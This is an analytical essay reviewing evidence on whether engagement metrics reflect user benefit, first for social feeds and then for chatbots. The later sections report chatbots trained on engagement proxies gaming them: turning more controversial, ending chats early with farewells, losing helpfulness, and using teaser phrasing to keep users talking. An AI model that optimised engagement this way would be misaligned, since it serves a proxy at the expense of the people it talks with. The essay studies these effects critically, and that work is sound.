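The evidence about users' experience is mixed. Data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, and many felt their feeds had got worse. But Cunningham and colleagues describe a holdout from the same year in which MSI ranking increased the number of people reporting the highest satisfaction by 0.5%. Another comparison, with a survey of 100,000 people, found no difference in general wellbeing after six months. Both comparisons are better evidence of MSI's effect than the summer surveys, since satisfaction could have fallen over the summer for other reasons.

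However, holdouts can't show how a ranking formula changes what publishers write. They compare users who see different rankings, but a newspaper or political party writes the same posts for both groups. If the formula encourages publishers to write angrier posts, people in the holdout see more of them too. In terms of the worked example with quality and temptation, Facebook could measure only the effect of picking different posts from the same pool.

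Several of the leaked Facebook documents suggest that the new algorithm changed what publishers and political parties posted. In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts, a list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying", drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. A Facebook researcher then found that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and saw a similar pattern at 13 other popular publishers and sites. In April 2019 colleagues reported that a Polish party's social media team had gone from half positive and half negative posts to 80% negative, and attributed the shift to the new algorithm. Spanish parties described being trapped in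 a cycle of negative campaigning.

This evidence is weaker than an experiment would be. Peretti had a commercial interest in the ranking, politicians have reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, and the study of comments found only a correlation. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a 43% rise in insults and threats on Spanish political pages, but that rise was measured over 15 months following the clashes over Catalan independence, which would have raised tempers anyway. Still, publishers, parties and Facebook's own researchers described the same incentive from different positions, and that incentive follows fairly directly from the points table. Facebook's vice president of engineering, Lars Backstrom, accepted that people would exploit any optimisation to some extent. A company spokesman denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions and said partisan divisions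 had been growing for decades.

The company's researchers paid particular attention to "downstream MSI", a term that raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. Posts that had been reshared many times in a chain were especially likely to contain misinformation and violence. In early tests, reducing this term for posts about politics and health reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. When Anna Stepanov, who led the team, proposed extending it to other subjects, Zuckerberg was willing to test it but not to launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to her notes. He was putting MSI ahead of a change intended to improve the feed, although Facebook had adopted the metric to support wellbeing and a healthier business.

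In 2021 Facebook went further for "civic" content, which includes politics. It stopped giving any weight in the feed ranking to how likely someone was to comment on or share a post. Backstrom said that for sensitive subjects the disadvantages of engagement metrics outweighed the benefits. Two other platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had also changed how they ranked political and health content.

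Facebook once counted every reaction emoji, including "angry", as five likes. It later cut "angry" to 1.5 points and planned to reduce it to zero around October 2020. After that, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing content while their activity stayed the same, according to Nieman Lab (2021), summarising a Washington Post report. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objects that the fivefold weight applied equally to "love", which people used 11 billion times a week, compared with 429 million for "angry". This is a fair objection to the idea that Facebook singled out anger for promotion. But if angry reactions were concentrated on a few inflammatory posts, the weight could have promoted those posts a great deal even though most reactions on the site were friendly.

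### Experiments whose results reversed

A company that demotes sensational content usually loses some engagement at first. In two experiments that ran long enough to measure later effects, the loss turned into a gain.

When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues, who cite Goodrow's account in Doerr's book. After three months, it was higher than in the group without the demotion. In his 2021 article, Goodrow put the gain at 0.5% over two and a half months.

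The other was the Facebook holdout described earlier, in which users with fewer quality rules were more active after a month but less active after two years. The early gain was small, about 0.4% more items seen. The rules against clickbait and "ad farms" (sites that exist mainly to show advertisements) mattered most.

If they had relied on an ordinary launch test, YouTube would probably have dropped a change that later increased watch time, and Facebook would have removed rules that kept people coming back. This is likely because people start opening an app less often only after many disappointing clicks.

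It is hard to know how common such reversals are, because companies publish few of their holdouts and people remember the surprising ones. Workshop participants generally believed that many quality measures increase long-term retention. The two experiments measured activity in both the short and long term, so they show that short-term engagement can be a poor guide to long-term engagement, but not that the people who stayed more active were better off.

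### Twitter: an audit from outside

In 2023, Twitter ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for at least two minutes. Milli and colleagues asked users whether they wanted to see the tweets this ranking chose. They pre-registered the study, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance, which guards against picking out favourable results afterwards.

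In February 2023, researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet. Because the second set already reflected whom people chose to follow, comparing the two sets showed what the algorithm added.

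| Outcome | Algorithm's tweets compared with the most recent ones (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Tweet expresses hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the opposing political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

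Among political tweets alone, the gap in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The algorithm made readers feel more of every emotion the survey measured, including sadness and anxiety. The researchers had expected it to make people happier and less angry, because they assumed a company would learn to leave its users in a good mood.

The last two rows bear most directly on Goodhart's law. Internal experiments at Twitter had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. Across all tweets, people slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, so engagement was a weak signal of what they wanted. That overall average hides the result for political tweets, where people liked the algorithm's choices less than the most recent ones.

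Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed ranked by stated preference, keeping the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the roughly 20 they had judged. This feed contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's own. But nearly all the improvement came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Milli and colleagues therefore warn that ranking by stated preference may reinforce what people already believe. When they broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile content fell greatly without an increase in tweets from the reader's own side. That suggests the problem can be reduced, although a simulation with only 20 tweets per person can't show what would happen with the thousands available to Twitter.

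The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they answered questions about every tweet instead of scrolling past most of them. The audit also covers only one period. It compared the tweets the algorithm chose with the tweets available, so if years of ranking had already led people to write angrier tweets, both sets would include them and the study would understate the total effect. On the other hand, a bad feeling after reading one tweet may not last.

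### What happened when companies switched ranking off

In tests on Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, chronological feeds contained a larger share of some kinds of poor content than feeds ranked by engagement. In 2020, Facebook and Instagram gave random groups of users roughly chronological feeds. Over the next three months, time spent fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, but the share of untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. In a similar comparison that Twitter had run since 2016, users with chronological feeds saw about 38% fewer tweets a day, but their rate of exposure to "marginally abusive" tweets was about 8% higher.

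This is important evidence against the simple view that algorithms make feeds worse, but Cunningham and colleagues explain why it isn't conclusive. The ordinary feeds in these experiments combined predictions of engagement with measures of quality, including penalties for misinformation and clickbait. Chronological order removed the predictions and also weakened many of the penalties. The 70% rise therefore shows that Facebook's ranking as a whole kept out untrustworthy content, but not that predicting engagement did so. Separating the two would take a third group with engagement ranking and no quality rules. The closest comparison is the Facebook holdout with fewer rules.

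Looking only at the posts people actually see is also a misleading way to check whether engaging posts are worse. Suppose engagement and quality are unrelated across all posts, and the feed shows those with the highest sum of the two. A post that is weak on one must then be very strong on the other to get in. Among the posts people see, engagement and quality will therefore appear to conflict, even though they don't in the full pool.

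Workshop participants still thought the conflict was real in many cases, especially for political and health content and for posts that spread through resharing. An internal Facebook analysis found that posts with the widest reach, particularly the top 1–2%, were more likely than average to strike users as "bad for the world". Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that people engage more with content as it approaches the limit of what the rules allow, even when they say afterwards that they didn't like it. But Goodrow wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline videos were more engaging on average, and noted that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views than videos saying the Earth is round. His comparison is not very informative, because a video's views depend on how often the site recommends it.

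The Twitter results are compatible with those of the 2020 Facebook and Instagram experiments. Milli and colleagues measured anger and hostility, while the 2020 experiments measured whether sources were trustworthy, and a feed can have both more anger and more trustworthy sources than a chronological one. The 2020 experiments also found no significant effect on how people felt about the opposing political side but, like other holdouts, they couldn't detect changes in what publishers chose to write.

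Facebook's staff discussed the same conflict internally. In documents that Gizmodo published, one employee called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal", because usage drops immediately when the company switches ranking off. The same employee thought that ranking made the overall experience worse and discouraged personal sharing. Repeated experiments support the claim about usage, but the claims about experience and sharing are one well-informed employee's judgement.

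### What courts have decided

In March 2026 a jury in Los Angeles found Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. Campaigners welcomed the verdict and another in New Mexico the day before (Common Dreams, *'Earthquake for Big Tech'*, 2026). In June a California judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

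The Los Angeles verdict is a legal finding about harm to one user, and a higher court may still reverse it. The jury did not assess how the average user fares or whether watch time generally tracks benefit. If a product helps most people slightly and harms a few badly, a jury could find it harmful in one case while a large experiment found an average effect close to zero.

Claims in other cases are still allegations until a court rules on them, including those in a further trial of Meta that opened in August 2026. Meta could face damages of up to $1 trillion in that trial, according to *Will Meta be found guilty of driving social media addiction?* (Hutchinson, 2026). But lawsuits also make companies' internal measurements public, and these can be useful whatever the court decides. Documents in a Massachusetts case against Meta, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, include a 2021 comparison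 of two ways to offer a setting that hides the number of likes on posts. When users had to turn the setting on themselves, 0.72% did. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. A company that judged demand from the first figure alone would have concluded that almost nobody wanted the setting.

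## Do return visits and time spent show that people benefit from a feed?

In the longest-running experiments at YouTube and Facebook, removing clickbait and tabloid-style content eventually led people to use the products more. That increase is evidence of benefit to users only if people mostly return to a feed because it benefits them. There is a reasonable case that they do. People click quickly, while a tempting headline is on the screen. By the next morning the headline is gone, and they can weigh what they got from yesterday's visit against other things they could do. Cunningham and colleagues define retention as a measure of "the active choice to use the platform". Similarly, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, users can keep scrolling on impulse, but they decide whether to open the app by reflection.

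Companies have some evidence that return visits reflect benefit. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting users' opinions of individual posts correlated with long-term retention. Other such models did not, and Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence on the question. The case for time spent is weaker, because if a person meant to look for five minutes and stayed for fifty, all fifty count as success.

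### Inferring benefit from the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and two colleagues at Meta (2024) use the timing of visits to try to estimate how much each user benefits. They borrow a distinction from psychology between fast, impulsive thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). They assume that a session full of tempting content may bring someone back within hours, but that this effect soon fades, while a useful session keeps bringing them back for longer.

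They describe visits with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Seismologists use similar models for earthquakes. Here the events are visits, and the expected rate of visits at time t is

rate(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum is over the user's past visits, and s is the time since each one. The base rate, μ, covers visits that past sessions don't explain. A session directly triggers α₁ extra visits through impulse and α₂ through utility, the researchers' term for benefit. These effects fade at rates β₁ and β₂, and Agarwal and colleagues assume that impulse fades faster (β₁ > β₂).

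To apply the method, a company starts with a numerical description of each item, which it can learn from engagement data. It assumes that each user has two unknown sets of preferences, one for what hooks them and one for what benefits them. Combining these preferences with the average description of the items in a session gives that session's α₁ and α₂. The company then searches for the preferences and fading speeds that make the user's actual visiting times most probable, and ranks items using only the preferences for what benefits the user.

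A made-up example shows what timing adds. Suppose time is measured in days, and β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, the values in most of the researchers' simulations.

| | Moreish session | Useful session |
|---|---|---|
| Extra visits through impulse (α₁) | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Extra visits through utility (α₂) | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Extra visits in the first 24 hours | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Extra visits after that | 0.04 | 0.15 |
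| Total extra visits | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both sessions lead to the same number of extra visits, so a simple count doesn't distinguish them. A company that counted only returns within a day would rate the moreish session higher. The useful session does better only later, when it brings the user back more than three times as often.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, given enough data, the method recovers the right values if users behave as the model describes. In their simulations, ranking by estimated utility gave users the highest possible utility. Ranking by engagement gave about half as much even when what hooked the user conflicted only slightly with what benefited them. But the researchers tested the method only on simulated users, and one set of simulations used about a million sessions from a single user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce that many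 sessions. A company could pool data from similar users, but it would first have to know that the same things benefit them.

The proof also requires that what the user sees doesn't depend on when they visited before. A real feed would violate this condition if, for example, it saved its most tempting posts for people who had been away.

The assumption that impulse fades quickly is more important. The method can separate a fast effect from a slow one, but it can't establish that the slow one is benefit. When Agarwal and colleagues made both effects fade at the same speed in a simulation, their estimates of the user's preferences became very inaccurate. If a habit outlasted the effect of a useful session, the method would count the habit as benefit and recommend more of whatever reinforced it. The researchers say they leave out long-term addictive use, and they accept that people may keep returning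 to a platform that doesn't serve their long-term goals.

Notifications cause a similar problem. A daily reminder unrelated to past sessions would mostly raise μ, so it might not distort the ranking of items, but it would raise the return rate. An alert about a reply to last week's comment is harder to deal with, because the old session then leads to a return days later, as a useful session would. Fear of missing out can also last for weeks, and a person who worries about what friends are posting may return however dull the previous visit was.

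Even if people returned only because they benefited, the number of visits would be a blunt measure of how much. Saig and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Learning to Suggest Breaks*, adapt equations that ecologists use for predators and prey. Good recommendations make visits more frequent, but frequent visits use up the person's interest, which takes time to recover. If the feed never suggests a break, their equations imply that visits eventually settle at

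visit rate = (r/u) × (1 − d/g)

where r is how fast interest recovers, u is how fast use depletes it, g is how strongly good recommendations encourage visits, and d is how fast visiting would decline without them. Doubling g from four times d to eight times d raises the visit rate by only a sixth. Visits also start to fall some time after interest has run down, so a company that watches the return rate will notice the problem late.

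### Habit and self-control

Experiments can measure how long habits last. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) describe one they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an Android app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

For three weeks the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use. Their use fell by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, this group still spent 12 minutes a day less on the apps than the control group did. Past use therefore affected present use for weeks, much longer than the brief impulse Agarwal and colleagues have in mind. This effect isn't necessarily harmful, since someone who has spent months finding good accounts to follow has a sensible reason to keep coming back.

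To find out whether people used the apps more than they wanted to, the researchers gave another random group a tool for setting daily limits that took effect the next day. 89% chose to use it, and the group's app use fell by an average of 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks. People who expected to stick to their own plans would have little reason to pay for a limit.

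Allcott and colleagues combined both results in an economic model and estimated that people would use these apps 48 minutes (31%) less per day if they had no self-control problems. The estimated reduction was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. A company that treated every minute as wanted would therefore overstate the time people would choose to spend, moderately on average and greatly for some users.

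The 31% figure depends on the model as well as the experiment. Participants came from Facebook advertisements, and reweighting the sample to match the US population raised the estimate. Participants also had guidance in setting limits that matched their ideal use, and an ordinary settings menu would probably have had less effect. Short videos have become much more common on these apps since 2020, which could have changed the result in either direction.

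The estimate is in minutes, so it doesn't separate opening an app too often from staying too long. But more than 70% of survey participants said that they often or always checked their phones immediately after waking up, which casts some doubt on whether opening an app is usually a considered decision.

People can overuse a product and still gain from it. Allcott and colleagues estimated that overuse costs $4.62 per person over three weeks, or about $20 billion a year across the United States. Estimates of what users gain from a single platform range from $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year. Most participants thought their smartphones made their lives better, although 19% thought the opposite.

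The effects on wellbeing were modest. The payments improved an overall wellbeing index by 0.09 standard deviations. The limits improved it by 0.04, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The gains came mainly from better concentration and less distraction. Neither treatment clearly changed happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety.

### What happened when people left

Researchers can also test whether people benefit from a feed by paying some of them to leave it. In an earlier experiment, published in 2020 by Allcott and other economists, people who deactivated Facebook for four weeks improved by 0.09 standard deviations on an index of wellbeing. The study's 1,637 participants were enough to detect a moderate effect but too few to compare small groups of users reliably.

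In a much larger later study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the 2020 US presidential election. They offered a random 27% of each sample $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks. They paid the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week, so the groups differed only in the payment and the length of the deactivation. Afterwards, participants reported how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

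| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in emotional state from leaving | 0.060 SD | 0.041 SD |
| New position of a person who started at the 50th percentile | 52.4th | 51.6th |
| Reduction in daily use of the platform's app | 37 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Reduction in daily use of all phone apps | 9 minutes | No clear change |

The Facebook result was statistically strong, but the Instagram result did not meet the researchers' threshold once they adjusted for the many outcomes they had tested. Across both platforms, the average change was equivalent to about 4% of people answering that they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes".

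Reason quotes the psychologist Christopher Ferguson, who argues that an effect must reach 0.41 SD before people might begin to notice it. His argument is a fair warning against describing these results as a mental health crisis, but the standard is demanding, since the average psychological intervention in a review that Allcott and colleagues cite improves wellbeing by 0.27 SD. Ferguson also points out that large samples can make trivial differences statistically significant, and that the three questions were not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety. Participants also knew they were in a study about leaving social media, which might have influenced their answers.

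The timing is another limitation, since the weeks before a presidential election are not typical. The benefits of leaving were not significantly larger for people who were more active in politics, which makes the timing less of a concern. Less than 1% of the people Meta invited completed the study, and all participants had been willing to leave for $25 a week. People who depend on a platform for their work or friendships may have been less likely to join.

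The control group had also left for a week, and once their payment ended, about 90% of them used the platform on any given day, as they had before the experiment. Those who stayed away felt slightly better on average. The platform therefore had a very high return rate despite a small negative effect on mood, so a high return rate doesn't prove that a platform makes people feel better. But mood is only part of user benefit. A person might reasonably accept feeling slightly worse in exchange for news, entertainment or contact with relatives.

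Time spent was no better as a guide to benefit. The effect of leaving did not differ significantly between heavier and lighter users. If each minute had the same effect, whether good or bad, leaving should have affected heavier users more. However, the comparison isn't precise enough to rule out a modest difference.

The study also compared the platforms mostly with other apps, not with time offline. People who left Instagram spent all the time they saved on other apps, and people who left Facebook spent about three-quarters of it that way. This fits the model by Anwar and colleagues, in which the value of using a platform depends on what the person would otherwise do. Leaving Instagram might have had a different effect if people had spent the time on something offline, such as walking.

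### Staying because everyone else does

Deactivation experiments ask people to quit an app while their friends keep using it. Suppose an app makes each student in a class 5 points worse off than if nobody used it, but a student who quits alone is 20 points worse off because they miss invitations and jokes. Each student would need 15 points in compensation to quit alone, so they all keep returning to the app, even though each would give up as many as 5 points to have the whole class quit.

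The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues call this a collective trap, and found it among American college students who used TikTok and Instagram. On average, the students wanted to be paid to deactivate their accounts if others kept theirs, but were willing to pay to have everyone deactivate, themselves included. The students had to value a situation they had probably never experienced, and college friendships may depend on these apps more than older adults' friendships do.

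This problem differs from poor self-control, because a student in such a trap can calmly and correctly decide to open the app every day. Returning is the student's best option as long as everyone else stays, so even a perfect method for separating deliberate visits from impulsive ones would count those visits as benefit.

### Why better ranking rarely shows up in wellbeing

When a feed changes how it ranks posts, any effect on wellbeing is usually too small to detect, though an effect might be expected if feeds affect wellbeing. Cunningham and colleagues found that ranking changes typically move broad outcomes by less than 0.05 SD, but their finding rests partly on published trials that focused on political attitudes and so are weak evidence about wellbeing. Facebook's 2018 survey, in which "meaningful social interactions" ranking made no difference to general wellbeing, is more direct evidence.

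If Facebook divided the 100,000 respondents evenly, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.02 SD, a third of the effect of leaving Facebook in the 2025 study. The new ranking therefore probably didn't cause a large average change in wellbeing in either direction. It also did not detectably improve the outcome that Zuckerberg had given as its purpose.

However, the survey can't show whether return visits track benefit, because it compared two versions of Facebook that people used in similar amounts. Leaving Facebook improved emotional state by 0.06 SD. If the effect were proportional to use, a ranking change that altered use by 5% would move emotional state by 0.003 SD, and an experiment would need about 1.7 million people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. The same calculation applies if use is slightly good for people, so we would expect a null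 result either way, unless the new ranking also made each minute of use much better or worse.

Averages can also hide effects on particular groups. Cunningham and colleagues note that a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them. In the 2025 deactivation study, women aged 18 to 24 improved by 0.111 SD when they left Instagram, compared with 0.041 SD for the whole sample. The researchers had not planned that comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation.

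Narrower questions sometimes detect changes that general ones miss. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general wellbeing did not change measurably. One platform at the workshop reported that "a narrow scope works". Reducing unwanted messages from strangers to teenagers is easier than making teenagers happier in general, and a company can do it without being able to show that teenagers are happier.

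Holdout experiments don't detect changes in what publishers write. They also wouldn't detect a collective trap, because people in both groups would still be on the platform with everyone they know.

### When a return visit is informative

A return visit shows that a person chose the feed over the alternatives at that moment. One alternative is sleep, and Anwar and colleagues mention that Reed Hastings, then head of Netflix, counted it among the company's competitors. A visit at one in the morning that replaces sleep raises the return rate as much as one that replaces ten minutes of boredom in a queue.

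Departures are probably more informative than returns. Habit, notifications and friends all encourage people to keep using a feed, so someone who leaves despite them probably gets little from it. A company could still misread a departure, such as when someone leaves a site for job seekers because they have found a job.

Differences in return rate between groups in a long randomised experiment are also more useful than the return rate itself, because friends, existing habits and notifications can't explain them. A company that compares frequent visitors with occasional ones can't rule out those explanations. When Allcott and colleagues estimated the effects of social media from comparisons without random assignment, the results were biased in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

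Random assignment doesn't help much, though, if the company is testing a new way to bring people back. An extra notification can raise the return rate for months without making any visit more worthwhile.

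## How do engagement signals get into a chatbot?

A feed ranks posts that other people have written, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so a company can use replies, ratings and return visits to change the content of the product as well as the order in which people see it. The four main ways to do this are to run A/B tests and release the version with the best numbers, train a reward model on users' behaviour, choose training examples by the reactions they are likely to get, and add features that encourage people to continue. Meta has used all four on its AI characters and has published an unusually detailed account of the results.

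### Choosing between versions

A/B testing can make a chatbot more engaging even if the company never trains it on user data. In its account of the ChatGPT update it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI says it tests promising models on a small number of users and compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use. If a company keeps the versions that do well on such measures, its chatbot will gradually acquire whatever qualities raise them.

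Slingshot AI uses an engagement signal to revise the system prompt of Ash, its mental health chatbot, in quick cycles. The system prompt contains the standing instructions that apply to every conversation. Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) describe the process in *SAGE*. AI agents analyse thousands of recent conversations and draft new prompts. After a clinical review, the company tests up to three of them against the current prompt for about 48 hours. It rules out any that do worse on its safety or sycophancy checks, then adopts the one that most increases the share of users who return the next day.

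Over eight cycles, the measured gains in next-day retention compounded to 29.4%. Zhu and colleagues estimated the true gain at 13.2%, after shrinking each winner's result towards the average to correct for luck (the regressional form of Goodhart's law). Taken individually, only two of the eight cycles had a clear winner.

A clinical questionnaire would measure benefit more directly, but Zhu and colleagues chose retention because the app logs it automatically, whereas many users never complete surveys. They also argue that Ash needs enough returning users before anyone can measure its long-term effects, and that people who use it more show greater improvement on a standard depression questionnaire. Only the last reason concerns user benefit, but the people in that comparison chose how much to use Ash, and some may have used it more because they were already recovering. Even if using Ash does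 help, the prompt changes that bring people back the next day may not be the ones that reduce their depression, and a person who feels better may have less reason to return.

### Training on users' behaviour

Users' behaviour can also supply the examples for a reward model. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in the April 2025 update. The Wall Street Journal reported in *Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google* that the company had trained GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, on users' choices between pairs of answers. In late 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted to make "better use of user signals", according to Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets*.

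Chai Research, whose app lets people chat with AI characters, published some of the first large experiments in using engagement signals to choose a chatbot's answers. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023), Irvine, Boubert and colleagues trained reward models to predict whether a user would continue the chat, accept an answer without asking for another, or do both. The app then generated several candidate answers and sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-n. New users tried the different versions for 30 days.

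| What the reward model predicted | Change in average conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
|---|---|---|
| User continues the chat | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Predicting continuation lengthened chats the most but improved retention the least. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the combined score probably did improve retention more than continuation alone, but it may not have outperformed the score for accepted answers. Continuation may have improved retention the least because people continue a chat for many reasons, including to correct a bad answer, but ask for another answer mainly when they dislike the first. Irvine and colleagues regarded engagement and entertainment as the sole purpose of a social chatbot, so they did not test whether the extra visits benefited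 users.

The choice of signal also affects how a chatbot behaves. Pang, Roller and colleagues (*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, 2023) trained models on conversations with BlenderBot, an early Meta chatbot, to predict different features of the user's next message. They kept the highest-scoring of 20 candidate replies in each conversation. Crowdworkers then compared these replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model checked them for problems.

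| Signal used to choose replies | Crowdworkers' net preference over the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User answers at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least five words and sounds joyful | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing replies that people were likely to answer made the chatbot more controversial and no more popular with crowdworkers. Pang and colleagues suggest that such replies may have provoked people into responding. The reported percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests about 200 replies per version, so the increase in unfriendly replies could easily be due to chance, and the increase in controversial replies might be too. Choosing replies that people were likely to answer joyfully halved the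 share of controversial replies, although Pang and colleagues point out that this could also discourage serious conversations about injustice or a bad day.

Training on heart reactions made a chatbot too quick to end conversations. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on the hearts people gave to answers from Meta AI, Meta's general assistant. They then trained three versions of the assistant that differed only in how much weight this reward carried alongside helpfulness and safety.

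| | No weight on hearts | Moderate weight | High weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts in a live test, compared with no weight | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. People often leave a heart as they finish a chat, and in the training data messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. In one example, the assistant answered a user's greeting with a farewell. The drop in helpfulness was probably smaller than the 16% fall in the score suggests. On the usual interpretation of such scores, a gap of 0.25 means that human judges would prefer the original version's answer about 56% of the time.

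Han and colleagues had good reasons to choose hearts. Users who gave hearts to more of the answers on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, and the reward model's scores correlated closely (0.95) with changes in the number of hearts across ten earlier versions of the assistant. But keen users may both give more hearts and return more often, in which case persuading people to give extra hearts would not bring them back. Han and colleagues report how the live test affected hearts but leave retention for future work.

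Hearts are also rare, appearing on only about one answer in 1,000. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) explains that a missing reaction is not a sign of dislike, because a reaction depends on both whether the user likes the answer and whether they bother to respond. Suppose users like 60% of answers and give a heart to one in 600 of those. Hearts then appear on one answer in 1,000, but users also like almost 60% of the answers without hearts. If cheerful farewells made users twice as likely to heart an answer they liked, the number of hearts would double even though users liked the answers no more than before.

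User signals can still be very informative when researchers extract them carefully. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on 186,000 examples of feedback from real chatbot conversations. The models matched or outperformed conventional reward models, and improved as the feedback came from more users. This is good evidence that ordinary conversations help to identify better answers, but it doesn't show that every reaction a product can count does so.

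### Features that keep a chat going

A company can also raise engagement through the product's design and speed. Meta let its AI characters send pictures without being asked, and credits this feature with most of a 2.1% rise in one of its two engagement measures. When Irvine and colleagues delayed each answer by one second, conversations became 3% shorter.

It is harder to trace why chatbots prompt users to continue a conversation. In March 2026, OpenAI announced in its *Model Release Notes* an update to reduce "teaser-style phrasing" in ChatGPT's answers, such as "You'll never believe…". These phrases encourage users to continue by hinting at something still to come. OpenAI didn't explain where they came from. Training on continued conversations could produce them, but so could imitation of online writing or an instruction in the system prompt.

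### Meta's AI characters

*CharacterFlywheel*, which Meta published in March 2026, covers 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta tested seven versions before the public launch in July 2024 and released the other eight by spring 2025. The stated goal was to increase engagement, and each version went through roughly the same cycle:

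1. Meta collects conversations with the current version, filters them for safety and privacy, and samples them so that no single character accounts for more than 3%.
2. Paid annotators compare two answers to the same message and choose the more engaging one. Meta trains its main reward model to predict their choices.
3. Smaller models, trained on users' behaviour, predict whether a person would reply within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up.
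4. Candidate models write several answers to each sampled message. Meta ranks them with the main reward model and uses the predicted user reactions as additional scores. The next version learns to imitate the best answers.
5. Reinforcement learning then raises the new version's score on the main reward model.
6. A seven-day A/B test compares the new version with the current one, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

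Users' predicted reactions influence the chatbot mainly by helping to decide which answers it learns to imitate. Meta gave annotators' choices the larger role because its data on users' behaviour was still noisy after extensive filtering. But the annotators were judging how engaging the answers were, so the main reward was also a proxy for engagement. Engagingness was hard to judge. In one experiment, a trained reward model matched a single annotator's choice about 60% of the time, hardly better than before training. When three annotators agreed, it matched them about 71% of the time.

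A new version of a chatbot can also pick up the style of old conversations used to train it. Meta removed all emojis from the answers before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number of emojis per answer still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 during reinforcement learning. Meta attributes this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages in its training conversations. Correcting the reward model would not have fixed this, so Meta also began to clean up the conversations.

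### Breadth and depth

Meta judged each version by two measures of engagement:

breadth = average over all users in the group of (days active ÷ days in the test)

depth = total messages sent ÷ number of users who sent at least one

Breadth is close to a return rate, since it rises when people come back on more days. Depth measures how much active users write. People who stop using the characters still count in the denominator of breadth, but not in that of depth.

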